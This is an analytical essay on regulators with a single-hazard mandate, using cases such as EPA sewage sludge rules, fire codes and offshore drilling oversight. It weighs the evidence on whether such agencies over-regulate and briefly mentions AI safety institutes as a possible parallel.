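# Single-hazard safety mandates: who pays when an agency must minimise one risk, and what follows for AI safety institutes

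## What a single-hazard mandate is and where its costs go

A single-hazard mandate is a legal or institutional duty to reduce one named danger, with no matching duty to count the effects on anything else. A fire authority, for example, answers to the public for deaths in fires, but usually not for what its rules do to rents or for the homes that builders decide not to build because of them. AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced AI models and study their dangers, may also fit this description where they concentrate on a few threats such as biological weapons and cyberattack.

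In *Breaking the Vicious Circle*, the US judge Stephen Breyer (1995) describes a sewage disposal rule that regulators had designed to save one life every five years. Zubler (1994), reviewing the book, summarises Breyer as saying that the rule would have caused two additional cancer deaths every year, or ten for each life it was meant to save, because it gave towns a new reason to burn their waste.

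The rule was probably the one that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed in *Standards for the Disposal of Sewage Sludge* (1989). Sludge is what remains after a treatment plant has cleaned wastewater. Congress had told EPA to protect health and the environment from "any reasonably anticipated adverse effects" of the pollutants in it. Towns that could no longer give their sludge to gardeners or bury it in a dedicated landfill would need another way to dispose of it, and EPA assumed for its cost estimates that 40 plants would turn to incineration. Incineration was already by far the most dangerous option, accounting for 12.0 of the roughly 12.3 cancer cases a year that EPA attributed to sludge.

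EPA's totals do not support Breyer's conclusion, however. The same proposal tightened the limits on incinerators, and EPA expected it to avoid 9.5 cancer cases a year, 9.4 of them through cleaner burning. Breyer's complaint is stronger if the incinerator controls are excluded. The remaining requirements would have cost about $54 million a year and avoided 0.1 cancer cases, along with about 100 cases of other illness, mostly from lead. (All the routes other than burning together caused about 0.22 cancer cases a year, or one every four or five years, which may be where Breyer's "one life" came from.) EPA could tighten the rules for landfills and incinerators together because Congress had given it authority over both. An agency in charge of landfills alone would have pushed sludge towards the incinerators without being able to make them safer.

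### The definition and its boundaries

A body has a single-hazard mandate if it is responsible for reducing one hazard, has power or influence over other people's choices, and has no duty to count its effects on anything else.

The target hazard is the danger that the body must reduce. Legislatures often define it more narrowly than the underlying problem. Whipple (1985), in *Redistributing Risk*, pointed out that Congress gave nuclear power to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and coal to EPA, which discouraged both agencies from considering the risks of energy as a whole. Whipple worked for the electricity industry's research institute and had an interest in the matter, but the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (1996), in *Health-Health Tradeoffs*, made the same complaint. Stricter nuclear rules make nuclear power more expensive, so utilities burn more coal, and the agency that wrote the rules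 has no authority over the resulting acid rain.

A regulator has power over other people's choices, unlike a charity that funds research on one disease. The definition also includes influence because some bodies shape what others do without being able to issue orders. Examples are a private committee that drafts a fire code and a government laboratory whose test results might sway a company's decision to release an AI model.

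A single-hazard agency lacks this duty because of law or institutional design, whatever its staff care about. In Whipple's example, the US Food and Drug Administration assumed that the law required it to eliminate cancer risks from food additives and not to compare them. It considered the artificial sweeteners cyclamate and saccharin separately, several years apart, and the United States ended up banning cyclamate and keeping saccharin. Canada did the reverse, which fitted the evidence better, since high-dose animal tests seemed to show that saccharin was more dangerous. A duty to count costs can also come from outside the agency's own statute. EPA published the costs of its sludge proposal under a presidential order that applied to agencies generally.

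A broad safety agency is responsible for several hazards, so it can weigh one against another. Sunstein imagines a rule on sulphur dioxide that increases carbon monoxide emissions. EPA has authority over both gases and could adjust its rules. But breadth is a matter of degree, and an agency that weighs every kind of pollution may still ignore effects on housing.

A single-hazard agency can produce bad results even when it is entirely honest, so its fault is different from regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it regulates. Zubler quotes Breyer as saying that bad results come from "well-meaning, intelligent regulators, trying to carry out their regulatory tasks sensibly", and Breyer called one of the causes "tunnel vision". The two faults can occur together. Sunstein expected interest groups to form odd coalitions behind rules that shift risks, or the cost of controlling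 them, onto others.

A single-hazard mandate is different from overregulation. The mandate only determines who must count what, whereas calling a rule excessive judges its results. A single-hazard agency that is short of money may regulate too little, and a strict rule with large uncounted costs may still be worth having. Whipple, who collected cases of safety rules gone wrong, accepted that many actions, and perhaps most, work without conspicuously shifting risk. He also wrote that no one knew how common the exceptions were.

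### Four kinds of cost

The most obvious cost is money. EPA estimated that its sludge proposal would cost $157.7 million a year, or $5 for each household that the treatment plants served.

The harm from delay is harder to see because it doesn't appear as an expense. Whipple complained that regulators were holding up new coal and nuclear plants for years over risks that were small compared with those of the older, dirtier plants the new ones could have replaced.

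A countervailing risk is a danger that a safety measure creates or increases. In the early 1970s, a US fire-safety rule for children's pajamas put TRIS, a flame retardant, next to children's skin. By Whipple's account, about five years passed before attention turned to the possibility that children were absorbing it and that it might cause cancer.

A rule can also lead to a forgone benefit, something good that never happens because of the rule. Whipple reported in 1985 that manufacturers were growing unwilling to make some vaccines, including the one against whooping cough, because of legal liability and the cost of licensing. Records of vaccine side effects don't include children who catch whooping cough because no vaccine was available. Sunstein calls such losses "opportunity benefits" and gives the example of drug screening, which keeps both useful and dangerous medicines from patients.

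These kinds of cost overlap. Delaying a new power plant costs its owner money and leaves the neighbours of the old plant breathing worse air. Side effects can also be good. EPA noted that a town that spreads its sludge on farmland instead of burning it saves fuel and emits less greenhouse gas. A side effect that reduces a danger other than the target is an ancillary benefit, and a fair count includes it.

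Many of these costs are spread across so many people that none loses enough to make objecting worth the effort. For example, according to EPA's *Standards for the Use or Disposal of Sewage Sludge* (1993), the final version of the rule, 656 commenters wrote in or spoke at hearings on the sludge proposal. Of these, 278 were municipalities, and EPA listed only 16 as individuals, although the proposal would have cost millions of households $5 a year each.

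The cities represented households' interests, since they ran most of the plants and would have paid first. Commenters and scientific reviewers told EPA that its risk estimates were too cautious for some disposal methods and not cautious enough for others, and that the rule would discourage farmers from reusing sludge. EPA also conducted a new national survey of sludge's contents. The final rule set numerical limits for 10 pollutants, down from 28 in the proposal. Its estimated cost was $45.9 million a year, less than $1 per household, and EPA now expected it to avoid between 0.09 and 0.7 cancer cases annually. Some of the change came from better data, so the comments don't fully explain it. But regulators seem to consider a diffuse cost when an organised payer bears it first and passes it on to the public, and the future tenants of an unbuilt block of flats have no such payer to represent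 them.

Other diffuse costs go unreported because no one can identify who bears them, or because they appear in another agency's statistics. Some are overlooked because protective measures have worked. Whipple observed that people had stopped worrying about botulism and whooping cough, and so paid attention to the small risks of the preservatives and vaccines that prevented them. Agencies may also be unable to trace these costs even if they want to. Sunstein warns that following a rule's effects through unrelated industries could take far more information than agencies can gather.

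### How a fire rule becomes law

Most building and fire rules in the United States begin as a model code, a set of rules that a private standards body writes and that has no legal force of its own. The main author is the International Code Council (ICC), which began in 1994 to unify three regional codes, according to Fine Homebuilding's *Deciphering Local Building Codes*. It publishes separate codes for fire, plumbing, energy and other subjects, and revises them every three years. Anyone who wants a change must win over qualified state and local officials, who cast the final votes online, according to *Understanding State and Local Code Adoption Processes*, a short primer.

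A state, county or city then turns the model code into law, usually by reference. The International Code Council explains that the new law names the code without reprinting it, and sets out in full only the local amendments. Lawmakers can adopt all or part of the code, or amend it (Fine Homebuilding, *How it works code changes*, 2012). The codes in force therefore vary from place to place. In April 2026, Wyoming was using the 2024 edition of the main building code and West Virginia the 2018 edition, while American Samoa was still using a code from 1964 (International Code Council, *International Codes-Adoption by State*, 2026). States also differ in how much they leave to local government. The International Code Council's *Code Adoption Process by State* (2019) describes one state whose codes cover only commercial buildings, so towns choose their own rules for houses.

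The legislature or council that adopts a code has a broad mandate and can strike out a requirement that costs too much. But the code is a long technical text that other people wrote, with a new edition due in three years, and no one in the process is required to weigh fire safety against rents.

In England, building regulations state in general terms what a building must achieve, such as a safe means of escape. Instead of relying on a private model code, the government publishes statutory guidance on how to comply, called the Approved Documents. Approved Document B covers fire. Developers may depart from the guidance, but they must then show that their design meets the regulations in some other way, which gives them a strong reason to follow it.

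In an American city, a fire official, often a marshal in the local fire department, applies these rules by reviewing plans, inspecting buildings and judging whether an unusual design is as safe as the one in the code. In England, the body that checks building plans consults the local fire and rescue service. In both countries, the fire specialist is responsible for fire safety, not for the rent on the finished flats.

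### Putting a price on a small risk

To compare a rule's costs with the deaths it prevents, officials need both in the same unit. In the standard method, which Waisman (2026) describes in *At Risk with No Benefit*, regulators convert expected deaths avoided into money using the value of a statistical life. The phrase misleads people because, as Zubler explains, no one would sell their life for money they would not live to spend, but people often accept small risks for small rewards, such as driving a little faster to arrive on time. Sunstein notes in *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Environment* that American agencies typically base their figures on what people are willing to pay for a little more safety.

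Suppose 100,000 people would each pay $50 to reduce their chance of dying in a fire by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $5 million, and on average one of them would be saved, so the value of a statistical life in this example is $5 million.

Suppose a fire rule costs $6 million today and will prevent one death in ten years and another in twenty. At $5 million per life, the benefits come to $10 million before discounting. Economists count a future dollar as worth less than a dollar now, so they find the present value of a sum that arrives in *t* years by dividing it by (1 + *r*)^*t*, where *r* is the yearly discount rate. At 5 percent, the life saved in ten years has a present value of $3.07 million and the life saved in twenty has one of $1.88 million, for a total of $4.95 million. Dividing that total by the $6 million cost gives a benefit-cost ratio of 0.83, so the rule costs more than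 it is worth.

At a discount rate of 2 percent, the benefits rise to $7.47 million and the ratio to 1.24, so the same rule passes. This is why people argue about the rate. The New Republic's *Your Money or Your Life* reports that Frank Ackerman and Lisa Heinzerling, two critics of cost-benefit analysis, think influential studies found safety rules wasteful partly because they discounted future gains in life and health heavily, at a standard rate of about 7 percent.

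The ratio also depends on which costs the analyst counts. If the rule delayed a few hundred flats by a year and this cost future tenants $2 million, the total cost would be $8 million and the ratio at 2 percent would fall from 1.24 to 0.93. A fire agency with no duty to count the tenants' loss would publish the higher figure, or report only the two lives saved.

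## Why one-hazard agencies may go too far

Breyer used "tunnel vision" to describe regulators who pursue one goal so zealously that they lose sight of its cost. One of his examples in *Breaking the Vicious Circle* is a toxic waste dump in New Hampshire. Spending an extra $9.3 million on cleanup raised the number of days a year a child could safely eat the site's dirt from 70 to 245. The site was a swamp where no children ate dirt or were likely to, and all the parties accepted that most of the volatile chemicals would evaporate by 2000 anyway.

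One bad clean-up proves little. The stronger claim is that the incentives of an agency with a single hazard to reduce will tend to make it repeat this mistake, even if its staff are sensible.

### The incentives

A fire authority that is held responsible for fire deaths but not for rents has a strong reason to concentrate on preventing deaths. Christopher DeMuth and Douglas Ginsburg, who both ran the White House's regulatory review office under President Reagan, wrote in 1986 that an agency succeeds by meeting its own goals as fully as possible, without balancing them against other worthy goals. Bagley and Revesz (2006), in *Centralized Oversight of the Regulatory State*, quote the passage to attack it. They also cite the political scientist James Q. Wilson, who observed that agencies concentrate on what they can measure. A fire authority can count deaths far more easily than it can estimate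 how much its rules raise rents.

Officials are also blamed more for harm they allow than for harm their caution causes. An official who approves a building where people later die will have to explain the decision, but no one will ask about the tenants who never found a flat because other buildings were refused. DeMuth wrote that regulators fear "above all a conspicuous disaster within their jurisdiction".

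The agency also doesn't pay for what it requires. Builders buy the extra staircase and tenants cover it in their rent, so the expense never appears in the fire authority's budget. DeMuth and Ginsburg described this as a way for agencies to spend society's money without asking the legislature for it.

The people who do pay may be too scattered to resist. The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that large groups rarely organise, because each member would benefit from a successful campaign whether or not they helped. Small groups whose members each have a lot at stake are much more likely to organise. Wilson similarly sorted policies by whether their costs and benefits fall on a few people or many. When a small, organised group wants a rule that many unorganised people will pay for, the small group usually wins. Future tenants are an extreme case, since many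 live elsewhere and don't yet know they will want a flat in the city.

The mandate may not tell the agency when to stop. American law requires the workplace safety regulator to ensure that "no employee will suffer material impairment of health or functional capacity", and nearly all the statutes EPA administers call for a margin of safety. Legislatures may have good reasons for giving an agency one job, but instructions like these don't help an official decide when a further improvement would be too expensive.

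An agency in this position will keep tightening its rules even when the extra safety is no longer worth the cost. In DeMuth's example, the agency eliminates 95 percent of a risk when eliminating 90 percent would have cost half as much.

### A worked example

A small model makes the argument more precise. Let *s* be the stringency of a rule, measured as the share of the danger that it removes. *H*(*s*) is the harm that remains, expressed in money, and *C*(*s*) is what people spend on complying. The agency chooses *s* to minimise

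*H*(*s*) + *w* × *C*(*s*),

where *w* is the weight that it gives to a dollar of other people's costs. For society as a whole, *w* = 1. The incentives above suggest that a single-hazard agency will use a smaller number.

Suppose the danger does $100 million of harm a year if no one regulates it, so that *H*(*s*) = 100(1 − *s*), and that *C*(*s*) = *s*/(1 − *s*), both in millions of dollars. Removing half the danger then costs $1 million, removing 90 percent costs $9 million and removing 95 percent costs $19 million. Going from 90 to 95 percent roughly doubles the cost, as in DeMuth's illustration.

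As the rule tightens, it prevents harm at a constant rate of 100 and adds costs at a rate of 1/(1 − *s*)², which grows quickly as *s* approaches 1. The agency stops tightening when the rate of harm prevented equals the rate of added costs multiplied by *w*, the weight it gives to costs, so 100 = *w*/(1 − *s*)². The share of the danger it leaves in place is therefore 1 − *s* = √*w*/10.

| Weight on other people's costs (*w*) | Danger removed | Remaining harm | Cost of complying | Total |
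|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 80% | $20m | $4m | $24m |
| 1 | 90% | $10m | $9m | $19m |
| 0.25 | 95% | $5m | $19m | $24m |
| 0.01 | 99% | $1m | $99m | $100m |

Society does best when 90 percent of the harm is prevented. An agency that counts each dollar of other people's costs as 25 cents goes on to 95 percent, and the extra 5 points prevent $5 million of harm at a cost of $10 million. An agency that counts each dollar as one cent goes to 99 percent, where the total burden is $100 million, the same as with no rule. An agency that ignores other people's costs entirely has no reason to stop at any level.

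An ordinary benefit-cost ratio would not reveal the first of these mistakes. The 95 percent rule prevents $95 million of harm for $19 million, a ratio of 5, so it looks excellent. Only a comparison with the slightly weaker version shows the waste.

In the model, an agency can also do too little. One that fears the regulated firms might count each dollar of their costs as four. It would then stop at 80 percent, leaving society as badly off as the agency that went to 95. An agency that counted only a quarter of the harm and a quarter of the cost would choose 90 percent, because the two errors would cancel out. The model therefore can't show that real agencies go too far, since that depends on how heavily they actually weigh costs and harms.

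### Tables of cost per life saved

Much of the evidence that one-hazard agencies go too far comes from tables that rank rules by cost per life saved. In *Breaking the Vicious Circle*, Breyer contrasts a rule on fire protection in aircraft cabins, which cost about $100,000 per life saved, with a hazardous waste rule that implied spending $4.2 billion to prevent one death.

In 1986 the economist John Morrall published an influential table of 44 rules. About half of them cost more than $26.8 million per life saved, in 1998 dollars, according to *Why we should discount the views of those who discount discounting* (Donohue, 1999). *Saving Lives* (Morrall, 2003) updated the work with 76 federal actions taken between 1967 and 2001. It still found wide differences in cost, and rules on accidents and heart disease saved lives more cheaply than rules on cancer.

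*Five-hundred life-saving interventions and their cost-effectiveness* (1995), by Tammy Tengs and colleagues at the Harvard Center for Risk Analysis, covered medical treatments as well as regulations. Tengs and colleagues collected published estimates for 587 measures and revised them where they could to fit common definitions. They measured net cost per year of life saved, so preventing a child's death counted for more than preventing a pensioner's. They reported a median of $19,000 per life-year for medicine, $48,000 for preventing fatal injuries and $2.8 million for controlling toxic substances.

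Tengs and the centre's director, John Graham, then examined 185 measures to see what a better allocation of spending could achieve. In her summary for the NCPA, a think tank, Tengs estimated that the measures cost $21.4 billion a year and saved 592,000 years of life. The same money could have saved 1,230,000 years if it had all gone to the most cost-effective measures. Graham used the term "statistical murder" for the gap, which came to about 60,000 lives a year.

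Fire rules don't look bad in these studies. Tengs and her colleagues put fire prevention in the injury category, and Breyer's example of a bargain is a fire rule. The tables mostly give an average for each measure, but the overshoot argument is about the last step of a rule that may be worthwhile overall.

The legal scholar Heinzerling (2002), in *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Misuse in the Debate over Regulatory Reform*, checked what had happened to the measures. Ninety of the 185 were environmental, and EPA had put only 11 of those into effect. Thirty-one were bans on asbestos products. EPA never imposed ten of these bans, and a court overturned the rest. In the larger study, nine of the ten most expensive measures controlled toxic substances, and no agency had adopted any of the nine. The most expensive, at $99 billion per life-year, was a control on chloroform from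 paper mills that had never been proposed.

This seriously weakens the argument that one-hazard agencies go too far, because agencies had often rejected these measures as costing more than they were worth. An agency that rejects measures for that reason is already limiting how far it goes.

It also means that Tengs and Graham were partly reallocating money that no one was spending. Tengs told the Senate in a statement that they had assumed only 20 of the 185 measures were not implemented at all. Heinzerling calculated that they must have treated at least 59 environmental rules as partly or fully implemented although no agency required them. Tengs answered that experts they had consulted said some measures might have been in use anyway. Heinzerling found it implausible that firms would voluntarily adopt such expensive controls when most of the benefit went to other people.

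Some measures had several cost estimates that differed widely. One estimate for controlling arsenic at glass plants was $2.3 million per life-year, and another was $51 million. The studies also left out the benefits of preventing nonfatal illness and damage to ecosystems. They discounted future years of life at 5 percent, so for a 35-year-old whose life was saved and who then lived another 42 years, the last year counted as about an eighth of a year. Discounting especially reduces the estimated benefits of cancer rules, because cancer usually appears decades after the exposure and mostly in old people.

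Morrall replied that most of the specific criticism of his table rested on "misrepresentations and mistakes", and Donohue defended discounting against an earlier article by Heinzerling. Tengs argued that without discounting, a government would always do better to bank its money and save more people later. Heinzerling called this argument specious, because an exposure that will cause cancer in thirty years has to stop now.

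Discounting probably doesn't explain the whole gap in cost per life-year between controlling toxic substances and preventing injuries. Removing 40 years of discounting at 5 percent would divide the toxin figure by about seven, to roughly $400,000 per life-year, which is still eight times the injury figure. But counting the omitted benefits would narrow the gap further, and many of the entries behind the toxin median were never real rules.

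The two sides disagree less about what the studies show about regulators than their tone suggests. Tengs told the Senate, "We did not conduct an analysis of the output of the regulatory system." Tengs (2002), in *A Response to Lisa Heinzerling's Article*, wrote that the result showed that moving resources to more cost-effective measures would save more lives for the same money. Heinzerling (2002), in *Reply to Dr. Tengs' Response*, insisted that nothing in the studies supported the charge of statistical murder through regulation. Heinzerling seems to be right, since more than half of the potential gain in lives came from medicine and less than 2 percent came from rearranging spending within EPA.

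The tables are decent evidence that Americans pay inconsistent prices for safety, but much weaker evidence that one-hazard agencies go too far. Bagley and Revesz point out that such studies show rules often fail to maximise net benefit, which could be because the rules are too strict or too lax.

### Reasons to expect too little regulation

Bagley and Revesz also dispute the claims about incentives, arguing that the theories give no good reason to expect a general bias towards strictness. They accept that agencies sometimes regulate too much, and cite the New Hampshire dump as an example. They don't claim that too little regulation is the more common error.

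Bagley and Revesz turn Olson's argument around. When EPA regulates a chemical, the benefits are spread across millions of people, while a few large firms pay. The American Chemistry Council, which represented 140 companies, had a budget of about $130 million in 2004. The three most prominent environmental groups had more than two million members and combined revenues of about $212 million, but spent only a small fraction of that on lobbying. Cary Coglianese, whose research Bagley and Revesz cite, studied 28 hazardous waste rules from 1988 to 1990 and found that industry sent 67 percent of the comments and environmental groups 2 percent. Companies and trade associations made up 91 percent of those who challenged EPA rules in the federal appeals court in Washington over the same period. In the model, pressure like this raises *w*, possibly above 1.

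The argument from blame works only if people can see who is at fault. Suppose EPA sets a limit that it believes leaves a cancer risk of 1 in 100,000, but thirty years later ten times as many people die as it expected. The victims will have been exposed to many other causes of cancer, so no one can trace their deaths to the limit, and the officials who set it will have moved on. Firms, however, feel the cost of a strict limit at once. Public fear doesn't reliably push agencies toward strict limits either. In a draft of their article, Bagley and Revesz note that people worry too much about nuclear power but too little about radon, a radioactive gas that collects in houses, and that EPA had done little about radon.

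Rules are also expensive for the agency, even if other people pay to comply with them, because it has to do the research, answer comments and defend the rules in court. After an ambitious start, the US auto-safety agency turned from writing safety standards to ordering recalls in the mid-1970s, under pressure from Congress and the threat of lawsuits. Jerry Mashaw and David Harfst, who wrote a history of the agency, found that the recalls had "no known effects on vehicle safety". Congress cut the money for research and rulemaking while raising the agency's total budget to a peak, and the agency never issued dozens of rules that would have been worth their cost. EPA was also slow, listing seven hazardous air pollutants in the first two decades of the Clean Air Act. In 1990 Congress lost patience and listed 189 itself.

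The staff may still lean towards strictness. Bagley and Revesz agree that most EPA employees identify strongly with its environmental mission, but they think that career prospects and professional norms restrain these loyalties, and that the president's appointees usually get their way on important rules. That is a reasonable answer for a large federal agency headed by a politician, but it seems less reassuring for a technical committee that few politicians have heard of.

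*Reforming Risk Regulation* (Noll 1996) explains the pattern in the tables differently. Politicians cannot judge most risks themselves, so they set up agencies that respond to the groups that take part in their decisions. Industry nearly always takes part, so regulation is usually lenient. When a scare draws in advocates of regulation, the agency becomes harsh. Legislators can also influence the outcome by deciding who bears the burden of proof. A drug company must show that a new medicine is safe and effective, but the Food and Drug Administration must show that a natural toxin in food is dangerous before it can set a limit.

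Noll's best example is the Atomic Energy Commission, which licensed American nuclear power plants. While environmentalists had no right to take part in its proceedings, it never refused or seriously delayed a licence. After Congress gave them that right, licensing became so slow and strict that, in Noll's view, it made nuclear power commercially unviable. The commission is an imperfect test of a single-hazard mandate because it was also responsible for promoting nuclear power, which helps explain its early leniency. Still, it is hard to explain by tunnel vision alone why the same agency became so much stricter once environmentalists could take part.

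### Where the argument holds

These objections are strongest for chemicals and pollution, where the harm is slow and hard to trace and large firms pay. Fire is different in both respects. A fire kills people at a known time and place, and an inquiry can find out who approved the building. The blame can also be deserved, as it was after the 2017 Grenfell Tower fire in London, where there was too little regulation.

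People who want stricter fire rules are also organised. Fire officials and engineers work on fire safety throughout their careers, and every few years the code process gives them another chance to push for stricter rules. The auto-safety agency needed research and rulemaking money that Congress cut, but a city can adopt a finished model code without doing much of that work itself.

Agencies sometimes appear to go too far because they are following their mandates. If a legislature orders an agency to leave a margin of safety and doesn't mention cost, officials who err on the side of caution are doing their job, and replacing them with more balanced people would change little.

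Those who pay for fire rules may not be absent when the rules are made. Developers are well organised and can be expected to object when a new requirement raises the cost of a project they are planning. However, their interests overlap only partly with those of future tenants. If all developers face the same requirement, they may recover some of the cost through higher rents or lower bids for land. Owners of existing buildings have even less reason to object to a rule that covers only new ones. Bagley and Revesz describe how a pollution rule that exempts existing plants protects their owners from competition, and a building rule could do the same for landlords. If a requirement makes small blocks of flats unprofitable on narrow plots, the builders who would have specialised in them may never go into business, so they won't be there to object either.

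## The case for giving an agency one job

Governments often respond to a disaster by narrowing a regulator's job. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress moved consumer protection out of the Federal Reserve's control and into a new bureau with no other purpose. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the US government split its offshore drilling regulator into three. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011, Japan took nuclear safety away from the ministry that promoted nuclear power. *Structured to Fail?* (Carrigan 2012) starts from these cases, in which reformers believed that a regulator with other duties had neglected to protect the public.

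Economists and political scientists have given several reasons for thinking the reformers were right, even if one-hazard agencies sometimes go too far.

### Effort drifts to what is measured

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models a worker with several duties, only some of which the employer can measure. Its leading example is a proposal to pay teachers according to pupils' test scores. Teachers would probably work harder on the basic skills tested, but they might do so by spending less time on curiosity, creative thinking and good writing.

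In the model, the worker cares about the total effort a job takes, not how it is divided, and so moves attention to whichever task pays more for the next hour. If the employer can't measure one task and so can't reward it, a strong reward for the other will draw attention away from it. The employer may do better to pay a fixed wage or split the job. When Holmstrom and Milgrom worked out the best way to divide tasks between two identical workers, one got all the easy-to-measure tasks and the other got the rest.

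Suppose a legislature tells a fire authority to prevent deaths and also to protect the supply of housing. Deaths are easier to count than unbuilt flats, so the officials would probably concentrate on fires and do little about housing. The legislature may do better to assign the housing duty to people who will work on it.

However, Holmstrom and Milgrom warned that their model exaggerates how freely an employer can divide work. A factory worker who hurries may do worse work, and the employer can't make one person responsible for speed and another for care. Building rules have the same difficulty. A second staircase makes escape easier but takes up floor space. Two officials can study these effects separately, but someone still has to decide whether to require the staircase.

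### Rival advocates find more evidence

Courts rely on a prosecutor and a defence lawyer to present opposing cases. *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) gave an economic reason for arrangements like this, and *Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003) summarises and extends it. A decision maker needs evidence on both sides of a question but can't verify how hard anyone has searched for it, so rewards can depend only on the decision that follows.

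Suppose a government can tighten a fire rule, relax it or leave it alone, and will change it only if it has evidence on one side and none on the other. Searching for evidence on either side takes effort and has a 50 percent chance of success. A single researcher who earns a bonus when the rule changes has a 50 percent chance of earning it after searching one side. Searching both sides gives the same chance, because half the time the researcher finds evidence on both sides or on neither, and the rule stays the same. The second search therefore adds work without making the bonus more likely. A bonus for leaving the rule alone wouldn't help, since the researcher could earn it by doing nothing.

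Now suppose the government hires two advocates. One earns a bonus only if the government tightens the rule, and the other only if the government relaxes it. Each earns it when their own search succeeds and the other's fails, which happens a quarter of the time. So a bonus of four times the cost of searching is just enough to make both search, and the government hears about both sides.

By this reasoning, a fire authority should argue for fire safety and leave rents to a housing ministry. Beniers and colleagues point out that many European governments prepare their budgets in a similar way. Spending ministries argue for more money, the finance ministry looks for cuts, and the prime minister or the council of ministers decides.

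The argument works only if both sides have advocates. Future tenants may have none, and then no one will answer the fire authority's evidence. Beniers and colleagues also assume that advocates can't hide what they find. In *Opinions as Incentives*, Che and Kartik (2009) consider advisers who can, and conclude that an adviser whose opinion differs more from the decision maker's has more reason to gather information but will reveal less of it. A fire authority might investigate a new rule thoroughly but withhold a finding that the rule would save few lives.

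### Clear responsibility, and what it leaves out

A single goal also makes it easier to tell who has failed. If a fire authority has no other job, its officials can't excuse a deadly fire by saying they were trying to keep rents down. Holmstrom and Milgrom reach a related result for individual workers. In their model, an employer should never make two people jointly responsible for the same task, because chance affects the results and sharing responsibility exposes two people to that risk when only one needs to bear it.

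Lee, in *Beyond Agency Core Mission*, uses the term "core mission model" for the view that each agency should have a narrow purpose and concentrate on the work central to it. Lee accepts that Congress can hold narrow agencies to account more easily, that their staff are more likely to be motivated and expert, and that they have fewer conflicting goals to balance. For example, it made sense for Congress to let the Securities and Exchange Commission, which protects investors, regulate the ballots that companies send to shareholders. The Food and Drug Administration would have had neither the interest nor the expertise to do so.

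But Lee argues that Congress created agencies to carry out all the duties it gave them. Statutes rarely name a core mission, and an agency that picks one for itself may neglect problems that no one else has the authority to address. The US Forest Service, founded in 1905, saw its main job as producing a steady supply of timber. When Congress later told it to protect wildlife too, it was slow to gather information about the spotted owl, which lived in the old forests that loggers wanted to cut. By the 1990s the owl was the subject of a bitter national dispute, which earlier research might have eased.

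The Federal Reserve was similarly responsible for regulating consumer credit before the 2007 mortgage crisis, but bank regulators saw their main job as keeping banks sound, and consumer protection came second. Lee cites the official inquiry into the crisis, which blamed the Federal Reserve for a "pivotal failure to stem the flow of toxic mortgages".

Supporters of narrow agencies can also cite both examples. The Forest Service and the Federal Reserve already had broad legal duties, and the extra duties did little good because staff didn't treat them as important. A legal duty to consider housing costs could have just as little effect on a fire authority. Lee's examples are therefore evidence against leaving a goal without a committed agency, but they don't show that adding the goal to an existing agency's duties will help.

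Creating a new agency for every goal also causes problems, because agencies with conflicting purposes have to settle their disputes and may duplicate each other's expertise. Lee proposes that Congress weigh these problems against the difficulty of managing conflicting goals inside one agency. Sometimes the broader agency will work better, especially if it gives the secondary task its own unit and a career path for the people who work on it.

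### Regulators with a second job

The most popular argument for narrow agencies is that a body can't promote an industry and police it at the same time. Carrigan tested a broader version of this claim by comparing US federal agencies that only regulate, those that don't regulate, and those that combine regulation with other work, such as making grants or providing services.

Between 2002 and 2008 the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that reviews agencies' spending, graded nearly every federal programme. Carrigan measured performance using only the results part of the grade, which rated how far a programme had achieved its goals, and averaged the scores of 1,062 programmes by agency, covering 144 agencies. A separate survey asked federal employees whether they knew how their work related to their agency's goals and priorities.

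| Kind of agency | Number | Average results score (out of 100) | Average share of staff who strongly agreed that they knew how their work related to agency goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation only | 11 | 63.3 | 31.9% |
| No regulation | 95 | 56.2 | 32.3% |
| Regulation and other functions | 38 | 47.9 | 29.1% |

The mixed agencies scored about 9 points lower than the other two groups combined. The gap stayed at about 9.5 points after Carrigan adjusted for an agency's funding and either its political leaning or the department it belonged to. Mixed agencies scored almost the same on their regulatory programmes as on their other work, so the difficulty of regulating doesn't by itself explain the gap. Most other combinations of functions made no significant difference, but mixing in services that federal employees provide directly did.

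*Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* (2018) finds that agencies with many programmes do badly largely because they are more likely to have to take conflicting positions towards the same people or firms. Staff who must both support and restrain the same person or firm become unsure which task comes first.

These findings are good evidence that mixed agencies have trouble meeting their goals, although only 11 agencies did nothing but regulate and the White House was grading its own administration. Agencies with more conservative reputations got noticeably higher scores under President George W. Bush. The findings are much weaker evidence for single-hazard mandates, because the scores don't show whether the goals were worth pursuing. A review of Carrigan's later book by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, points out that a heavy-handed regulator could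 score well while destroying an industry. An agency that only regulates may also have a duty to weigh costs, so although Carrigan's results suggest that a regulator shouldn't also run a grant programme, they are little help in deciding whether it should ignore rents.

### Offshore drilling before Deepwater Horizon

The Minerals Management Service (MMS) looked like a clear example of an agency with conflicting jobs. It collected the government's revenue from oil and gas, leased areas of the seabed to drilling companies and regulated the safety of their rigs. Inspectors in one Louisiana office had accepted meals and hunting trips from the industry. After the Deepwater Horizon explosion in 2010, Interior Secretary Ken Salazar said that the agency had "three distinct and conflicting missions" and ordered it to be split up.

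Carrigan thinks this explanation is too simple. MMS existed because an earlier division of labour had failed. Before 1982 the US Geological Survey, a scientific agency, collected the royalties, and did it so badly that the government was losing several hundred million dollars a year. It also shared management of offshore drilling with another agency, and the two coordinated poorly. MMS combined leasing and safety so that their staff could cooperate, but kept the revenue collectors in a separate division with its own offices and systems. Carrigan found little sign that the collectors had weakened safety regulation. Their main problem was that they were too separate from the offshore staff to audit the companies properly.

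Carrigan argues that leasing won over safety because politicians and the public wanted more oil. The two jobs were close enough to conflict, but that doesn't explain which one won. Leaving aside budget hearings, MMS officials testified at 21 congressional hearings that dealt with offshore regulation between 1982 and 1993, and at none between 1998 and 2009. From 1983 to 1996, Congress cut the leasing programme's budget much faster than the safety programme's. After 1996 both budgets grew, but leasing's grew faster. Carrigan doubts that a separate safety agency would have acted very differently, since it would have faced the same Congress.

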